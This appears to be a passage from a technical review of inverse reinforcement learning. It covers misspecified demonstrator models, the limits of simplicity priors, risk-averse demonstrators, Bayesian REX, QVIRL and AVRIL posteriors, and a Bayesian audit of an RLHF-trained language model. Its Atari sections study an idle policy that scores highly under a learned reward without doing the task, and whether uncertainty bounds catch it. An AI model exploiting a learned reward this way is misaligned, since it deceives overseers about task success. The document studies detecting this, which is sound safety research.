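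Suppose the record shows a driver steering at 10.0372 degrees. The construction changes the model under one very different reward, making the driver far more likely to pick angles within a tiny fraction of a degree of that value. The range is so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes, yet the recorded angle becomes overwhelming evidence for the different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the demonstrator happened to take.

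Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least κ as the reward weights change. Then

E[ ‖inferred weights − true weights‖² ] ≤ 2D/κ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and those given by the learner's model under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model that halves D also halves the bound on the squared error.

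At the fork, when the true β is 0.5 and the assumed β is 1, D is 0.096. If the penalty can be anything from 0 to 10, κ is about 0.0025 and the bound allows an error of up to 8.8, while the actual error is 3. If the penalty can be as high as 20, κ falls to about one ten-millionth and the bound allows an error of up to 1,300. The formula is therefore useful only where the demonstrator's choices still change noticeably with the reward.

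Hong and colleagues also bound D by a multiple of the error in the discount factor. This doesn't contradict the loan example, because they cap the size of rewards, which limits the loan, and assume that only one reward fits the data best. Even so, with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula only limits D to about 9. Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward is rare, and that two rewards with nearly equal weights can rank policies in opposite orders.

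The experiments support the hopeful view for simple rewards. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator. They then recorded 10 people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from a near-optimal player towards the real players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. The reward in each of these tests had only one unknown number, so there was little chance for gains and losses to cancel.

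The curvature assumption can also fail in simple navigation tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound in such a case could infer a catastrophically bad reward "without knowing it".

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of the demonstrator harms reward inference more than the demonstrator's irrationality does. Learners that knew the demonstrator's bias inferred the reward about equally well for many kinds of bias, while learners that assumed Boltzmann-rationality did much worse. In one example, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to enter the plan. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

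### Preferences or mistakes

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a demonstrator by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. A demonstrator who always takes the long route at the fork could have any of these pairs:

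- a sensible planner and a reward that penalises the red tile;
- a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the demonstrator did, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator did and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with the sign of every reward reversed.

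In the previous cases of ambiguity, the learner could often narrow the set of rewards by watching the demonstrator in another environment. That doesn't help here, because planners like these can account for any behaviour in any environment.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this doesn't help either:

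1. Take the simplest pair that explains π. A short program can apply its planner to its reward and produce π.
2. A few more instructions turn π into the planner that ignores rewards, and add a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few instructions. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

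They also argue that the true pair is probably much longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy the learner chooses, some reward makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

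The proof depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program. The more important reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add what they call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the planner that always does its worst.

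Subtler cases are harder to resolve. For example, a demonstrator who crosses the red tile every day may not mind it, or may never have noticed it. Asking them would help, but an answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the learner has to assume that people answer honestly and know what they want. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

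### Demonstrators who avoid risk

Most models assume that demonstrators care only about the average return. Suppose the red tile is slippery, with a 5% chance of a fall that is as bad as 60 extra steps. On average, the risk of crossing it is as bad as 3 extra steps, which is less than the 4 extra steps of the long route. A demonstrator who judges each route by its worst tenth of outcomes counts the risk as 30 steps and takes the long route. A learner that is given the 5% figure but assumes the demonstrator is indifferent to risk concludes that a fall is at least as bad as 80 extra steps.

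That error makes the robot too careful, but the opposite error is dangerous. A demonstrator who ignores a 5% chance of falling will keep crossing even if a fall is as bad as 500 steps. The learner concludes that a fall is at most as bad as 80 steps, so it will accept a 50% chance of falling to save 50 steps.

Majumdar and colleagues proposed a method in 2017 to infer both the demonstrator's attitude to risk and their cost function, and Singh and colleagues developed it further the following year. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead infers a probability distribution for the reward of each action. The method compares distributions of returns, where one distribution dominates another if its chance of exceeding any given threshold is at least as high. The learner looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns come as close as possible to dominating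 its own, and trains its policy to optimize a risk measure such as CVaR.

In a 5×5 grid, a risk-averse demonstrator could walk to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied from visit to visit. They chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The new method identified both goals and the variability of the second goal's reward. Bayesian IRL estimated the average rewards reasonably well but missed the variability.

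Wu and colleagues also tested simulated robots with rare penalties. For example, a robot that ran too fast had a 10% chance at each step of losing 70 units of reward. Each learner had 10 demonstrations from a risk-averse demonstrator. ValueDICE is an earlier imitation method that considers only average returns.

| Average return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
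| Wu and colleagues' method | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

These results show how much a roughly correct risk model can help. The researchers trained the demonstrators with CVaR and gave the learner the same measure, which the user has to choose by hand. Wu and colleagues report that other risk measures work if they are not too far from the demonstrator's, and they leave learning the measure to future work. The grid example has another explanation, since someone who avoids a goal nine times out of ten may like it less.

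### Which guarantees fail silently

Some guarantees weaken in proportion to the error in the model. Others still produce a small number that no longer means anything.

| Guarantee | Effect of a wrong demonstrator model |
|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's return within ε of the demonstrator's | None, because it uses no such model; the policy loss can exceed the demonstrator's own by at most ε |
| Villin and colleagues' bound on transfer | Adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality |
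| Hong and colleagues' bound on the reward weights | Grows with D if the curvature assumption holds; otherwise fails silently |
| VaR of the policy loss, and the PAC target for queries | Fails silently as the posterior narrows around a wrong reward |
| Accuracy of the estimated feasible reward set | Fails silently, because the set can exclude the true reward |
| Sets based on declared limits, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* | Fails silently if a limit is too low, unless no reward fits at all |

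The added error in Villin and colleagues' bound can be small. At the fork, a demonstrator with β = 0.5 scores only about 0.1 less than the behaviour that a model with β = 1 treats as optimal, when the score includes the bonus for unpredictability.

Fast convergence does not protect against a wrong model of the demonstrator, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result only brings the learner close to the best-fitting reward in its class. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states the same limitation explicitly. If the behaviour model is wrong, its method still returns a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the demonstrator's, and its error bounds cover only errors made within the model.

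### Testing the model at a second fork

The learner can estimate β in a task where it already knows the reward. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two safe routes, one three steps shorter than the other. If β is 0.5, they take the shorter one 82% of the time. From a hundred trips, the learner can estimate with 95% confidence that β is between about 0.33 and 0.67. Given log-odds of −3 at the original fork, that range for β puts the red tile's penalty between 8.5 and 13, which includes the true value of 10.

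This works only if the demonstrator is equally rational in both tasks, which may not be the case. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people attend to different features when a robot asks for a targeted demonstration, so the paper's method uses separate rationality coefficients for the initial and targeted demonstrations. However, the researchers tuned these coefficients with simulated feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and varies the coefficient from one response to the next. It argues that lowering the coefficient for every response to a misleading question also discards the answers of people who avoided the bias.

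Demonstrators who are still learning the task are harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that the demonstrator's average loss shrinks towards zero, we can infer only their preferred action in each state. Bounding the error in the reward itself requires a stronger assumption, such as that the demonstrator is close to Boltzmann-rational.

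A learner can also keep several models. If it allows β to be 0.5 or 1, choices at the original fork can never distinguish a penalty of 10 from a penalty of 7, because both pairs of β and penalty predict the same choices. The posterior therefore keeps both possibilities. In the building with the eight-step detour, crossing the tile could be worse than going round by 2, or better by 1, so a cautious robot goes round, whereas a robot with the single wrong model would cross.

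Validation on held-out behaviour can distinguish the models only if that behaviour comes from a different kind of choice. The wrong model would perfectly match held-out trips from the original fork, where 4.7% take the short route. At the fork with the eight-step detour, the wrong model predicts that the demonstrator will cross the tile 73% of the time, while the right one predicts 27%. If the demonstrator crosses on three trips out of ten, the odds of the right model over the wrong one increase by a factor of about 55. Such a test cannot rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, because it predicts the same choice as the true planner at every fork.

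## Whether the guarantees survive in large problems

Brown and Niekum's VaR bound depends on the best possible return under every sampled reward function, so the learner has to solve a planning problem for each one. That is manageable on a small grid. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for an Atari game played from screen images. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

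### Comparing recordings instead of planning

Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), gets round this by using a person's comparisons of whole demonstrations. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ, the probability that the person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

P(j preferred to i | R) = exp(βR(τⱼ)) / ( exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)) )

The Boltzmann-rational likelihood compares each demonstrated action with every alternative the demonstrator had, so the learner has to plan to find the value of those alternatives. The pairwise formula compares two recordings, and the learner only has to add up the rewards in each. At the robot's fork, a person ranks the long route above the short one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(c − 4))), where c is the red tile's penalty. The learner can calculate this probability for any c from the feature totals of the two routes, (6,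 0) and (2, 1), even if the building has a third route that nobody recorded.

Bayesian REX builds on T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy on the learned reward. Because the rankings show what separates worse behaviour from better, the policy can outdo every demonstration, and Brown's dissertation reports that it did so in seven of eight Atari games. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no human rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds more and more random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may fail in complex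 tasks, and that a policy trained on a fixed learned reward can reach states unlike any in the demonstrations. T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function, with no measure of how uncertain it is.

Sampling every weight in a deep network would still be slow, so Brown and colleagues first train the network, then freeze all but its last layer. The reward becomes R(s) = w·φ(s) again, with 64 learned features in φ, and the random walk changes only w. The learner adds up each demonstration's features once and stores the totals, so checking a new w against 12 demonstrations takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. With 66 comparisons, one for each pair of the 12 demonstrations, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

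Evaluating a policy also takes little computation with the stored totals. The learner runs the policy 100 times, averages the feature totals, and multiplies them by each sampled w. It then sorts the resulting returns and reports the 5th percentile as a lower bound.

Bayesian REX bounds a policy's return, whereas Brown and Niekum's original method bounded its policy loss. Computing policy loss requires planning, which Bayesian REX avoids. Users can therefore rank policies with the new bound but can't tell how far any of them falls short of the optimal policy. They could recover part of that information with little computation by subtracting the best demonstration's return from the policy's, as BROIL's baseline regret does, since that needs only feature totals.

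### What the rankings cost

Learning from rankings takes less computation, but it produces worse policies when there are very few demonstrations. On random 6×6 grids, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX random trajectories ranked by the true reward, and gave ordinary Bayesian IRL the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two demonstrations, the average policy loss was 1.78 for Bayesian REX and 0.04 for Bayesian IRL. With five, the losses were 0.42 and 0.03, and with ten, both were about 0.02. Two ranked trajectories give the learner only one comparison, whereas it can learn from every step of an optimal demonstration.

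The advantage reverses when the demonstrations are poor. Given 30 of the random trajectories, Bayesian IRL treated them as good behaviour and had a loss of 3.16, while Bayesian REX used their ranking and had a loss of 0.006.

In the Atari tests, the learner had 12 mediocre demonstrations with the game score hidden. The table shows average scores for policies trained on the mean of the posterior.

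| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

These are strong results for 12 recordings, but the experimenters ranked the recordings by true game score, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. Averaging over the posterior also helped in one game, Enduro, where the policy scored 488, compared with 135 for a policy trained on the single most probable reward function.

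### The policy that does nothing

A learned reward is most dangerous when a policy can earn a lot of it without doing the task. Brown and colleagues tested whether the bound detects such policies by evaluating one that never presses a button. In some games, this policy keeps the player alive with a score of zero until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps. They compared it with four policies at different stages of training. Each cell below gives the mean return over the posterior, then the 5th percentile.

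| Game | Idle policy | Weakest trained policy | Strongest trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 / −1,557 | 17.1 / 7.9 | 57.6 / 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 13.9 / 6.2 |
| Enduro | 246 / −32 | 325 / 48 | 526 / 193 |
| Seaquest | 2,472 / 843 | 24.3 / 10.8 | 55.8 / 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 / 3.8 | 45.1 / 20.6 | 150.5 / 63.8 |

The bound is most useful in Beam Rider. The idle policy has the highest mean there, so a user who looked only at the mean would have picked it, but it also has by far the lowest 5th percentile. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone was enough to rank the idle policy last. In Breakout, the bound still ranks the idle policy slightly above the weakest trained policy.

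In Seaquest the bound fails badly. Nearly all the sampled reward functions seem to give a small reward for each step survived, and the idle policy survives 44 times as long as the strongest trained one. The idle policy's 5th percentile works out to about 0.008 per step, compared with 0.011 for the strongest policy, but its total is over 30 times higher. A percentile over the posterior does not protect against an error that nearly all the samples share.

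Length also distorted the results for recordings that one of the researchers made by hand. In Space Invaders, a recording of a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired got a higher bound than one of a player who shot two columns of aliens. When the researchers cut every recording to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring recordings had the highest bounds.

The bound can also be too low for good policies. A policy that scored 401 in Breakout had a 5th percentile of −370, far below the idle policy's. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the rankings were consistent with breaking the upper bricks being bad. After the researchers added one recording of this policy, ranked best, and one of the idle policy, ranked worst, the high-scoring policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's was −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one low-ranked recording of the idle policy lowered its bound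 from 843 to −578.

Simpler measures of uncertainty were not clearly worse at detecting the idle policy. An ensemble of five separately trained T-REX networks ranked the idle policy below all four trained policies in every game, including Seaquest, but in three games its bound also ranked the strongest trained policy below the weakest. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, gave the idle policy the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest.

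### Hazards the features leave out

Freezing the features limits the uncertainty the posterior can represent. If the network learns its features from recordings in which the red tile barely appears, none of the 64 features may respond to it. Every sampled reward function would then give the tile the same reward as ordinary floor, so the posterior would show no uncertainty about the tile, even with more samples.

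Brown and colleagues try to prevent this by training the features on several tasks at once. The network uses the features to predict the player's action, the next state and the time between two frames, to reconstruct the image, and to rank the demonstrations. These tasks favour whatever is common or large on the screen, which may not be what matters. In Space Invaders, the reconstructed images seemed to leave out the player's own ship. The researchers think the features probably still contained it, but they leave detecting missing features to future work.

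### Working backwards from the values of actions

Bajgar and colleagues keep the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and avoid planning in another way. Their method, Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), infers a distribution over the optimal action values Q\* and derives the rewards from it. Getting from a reward function to its action values requires planning, but the reverse takes one step, because the Bellman equation says that

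R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[ max over b of Q\*(s′, b) ]

In the two rooms with a door, staying in the study forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. If pushing the door from the hall is worth 9, the reward for a push must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If pushing is worth only 4, the reward must be −5.

QVIRL uses variational inference, which replaces random sampling with a search for the best-fitting distribution in a chosen family, in this case Gaussians. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, and numbers that determine how the values are correlated. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

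The correlations have a large effect on how much the rewards vary. Suppose the value of pushing and the value of being in the study each have a standard deviation of 2. The reward for a push then has a standard deviation of about 2.7 if the two values vary independently, but only 0.2 if they rise and fall together.

The maximum in the formula is harder to handle, because the larger of two Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian. For two independent action values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger averages 0.56. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961, which treats the maximum as a Gaussian with the right mean and variance and includes the actions one at a time. A simpler option is to take the action with the highest mean and ignore the others. In this example, that would value the next state at 0 instead of 0.56, and so overestimate the reward for getting there.

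### How wide the posterior should be

In the grid tests described earlier, QVIRL's intervals for the true reward were about as well calibrated as those of a slow MCMC method. For the demonstrator's action probabilities, both methods' 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time.

The older approximation that did much worse in those tests was AVRIL, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). AVRIL learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on language-model distillation, explains that AVRIL's likelihood does not depend on the reward, so the training objective needs an extra term to link the rewards to the action values. One set of action values implies one reward function, so enforcing this link tightly makes the distribution over rewards very narrow.

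The user has to choose how tight to make AVRIL's constraint. Bajgar and colleagues tested several strengths on a 3×3 grid. At a strength of 0.2, five of the nine rewards had standard deviations below 0.2, whereas MCMC gave those rewards standard deviations between 40 and 64. At 0.5, eight of the nine fell below 0.001, while at 0.1 the posterior returned to the prior. A VaR computed from such a posterior would mostly reflect the chosen strength. However, the AVRIL paper describes the method as a way of learning a policy, with the reward serving as a regulariser, and a user who wants only a policy may not care how wide the posterior is.

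Safety depends most on the tail of the posterior, where QVIRL is weaker. The next table compares policies that maximise the mean return with policies that maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. The last column uses the MCMC posterior to evaluate every policy.

| Posterior | Policy maximises | Return under the true reward | Average in the worst tenth |
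|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| MCMC | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL's posterior, maximising CVaR lowered true return by about 4 points and raised the worst-tenth average by 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4. On these grids, an engineer who used QVIRL to run something like BROIL would give up some return for almost no added protection against the worst outcomes.

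The approximation does work in a simpler case, the grid in which a cautious robot goes round one tile of unknown reward. The prior for that tile had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the only demonstration was consistent with either crossing it or avoiding it. With rewards set to their posterior means, crossing was worth 8.0 and going round 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the rewards lowered the value of crossing to 2.7. Every other reward on the grid was known almost exactly, so the result depended on a single well-estimated distribution.

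### From grids to pixels

QVIRL also runs in problems far too large for MCMC. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and in a highway driving simulator, it matched the demonstrator with fewer demonstrations than the other methods needed, and its performance varied less between runs. The advantage disappeared with more data, since every method matched the demonstrator with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulator.

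For two Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues trained each method on 20 demonstrations from a near-optimal player. In Pong, QVIRL averaged 19.7 points, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that infers no distribution, and 19.1 for behavioural cloning. In Space Invaders, the scores were 701, 740 and 597, respectively. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor. These scores aren't comparable with those of Bayesian REX, which learned from weak players and relied on rankings.

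QVIRL therefore gives up little performance in exchange for a posterior. It is much less clear whether that posterior is accurate when QVIRL learns from pixels. QVIRL predicted held-out actions better than the other methods, but a model can predict a good player's actions and still be wrong about the reward in states that good players avoid. Calibration was tested only on the grids, where MCMC could provide a posterior for comparison.

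There is reason to expect the guarantees to change when states are continuous. On a grid, Bayes' theorem fixes the balance between fitting the demonstrations and staying near the prior. With continuous states, QVIRL compares its rewards with the prior only at a sample of states, and the user has to choose the weight of that comparison. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to this weight, but a bound in the far tail could be more sensitive to it than the average score is. They also recommend training on extra transitions from outside the demonstrations, because the posterior is not trained on states for which there is no data.

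### Auditing a language model

Planning is less of an obstacle with language models if the learner treats a whole response as one action. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's approach to these models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian posterior to infer what a model's training rewarded.

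The experiment uses a base language model and a copy trained with RLHF to avoid toxic text. Both models respond to the same prompts. The learner assumes the trained copy's response is usually better and applies the same pairwise formula as Bayesian REX. The learned reward is again linear in frozen features, which come from the language model. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward during RLHF, so the researchers could check the learned reward against it.

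With an 8-billion-parameter model, the inferred reward was higher for the trained copy's response in 77% of pairs, and the predicted probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average. In a similar test of helpfulness, the figure was 73%. Bou and colleagues then used the mean inferred reward to train the base model. With a posterior from the first fifth of the data, the model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments. With later posteriors, it produced fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

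The uncertainty estimates had one practical success. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished those prompts from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own output scored below 0.6.

Two other results are weaker evidence than they look. The first is the correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and a response's distance from the training data. A linear reward with independent Gaussian weights nearly guarantees this, because its variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, which grows as a response moves away from the average. The second is the shrinking posterior, which the researchers treat as evidence that ambiguity is falling. The posterior shrank greatly between the single-round and five-round versions, but accuracy did not improve,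 going from 76% to 75%. The misspecification results also showed that a posterior can narrow around the wrong reward.

### Seven videos and a robot arm

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on a real robot arm. The method estimates how risky it is to carry one object near another, such as a cup of water near a laptop. The prior comes from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The likelihood comes from seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person moving objects around a table. If people keep a cup well away from some object, the method infers that bringing the cup close to it is risky.

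In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky each path was. The method's paths got the best rating 134 times out of 224. A person steering the arm got it 62 times, and two robot policies trained on about 30 demonstrations got it 13 and 14 times. Counting the top two ratings together, the method and the person scored almost the same, at 196 and 191.

This is impressive for seven videos, but a conventional path planner with a safety margin did the steering, so the comparison tests the planner as well as the risk estimates. The raters judged how risky the paths looked rather than how often something spilled. The method outputs a score meant only to rank situations, not a probability of harm. Chen and colleagues point out that a proper probability would require data on unsafe behaviour, which they deliberately did not collect, so they drop the part of Bayes' formula that needs it. The score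 therefore can't be used to calculate the VaR or CVaR of a loss.

### Checking a bound without knowing the reward

In large problems, a bound computed from the posterior is an estimate, and no theorem limits how far off it can be. Brown and colleagues state that their bound is safe only if the features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly and the rankings are accurate. QVIRL's bound would also depend on its Gaussian approximations. Sampling error, which Brown and Niekum's binomial calculation covered, is now a minor concern. Bayesian REX keeps about 9,750 samples in its Atari tests. If they were independent, sampling error would typically shift the 5th percentile by only 0.2 percentage points.

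The method is fast enough to allow a useful test. An engineer could draw a set of weights from the prior, use them to simulate a ranking of the 12 demonstrations, compute the bound for a fixed policy, and check whether the policy's return under those weights exceeds the bound. At five minutes each, 100 repetitions would take a little over eight hours. If the bound held in only 70 of them instead of about 95, the sampler would be at fault.

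The simulated rewards would use the same 64 features, however, so the test would never reveal a missing feature. It also might not have caught the idle policy in Seaquest. That problem arose because all 12 demonstrations came from a program that was learning to play, so they gave no evidence about a player that does nothing.
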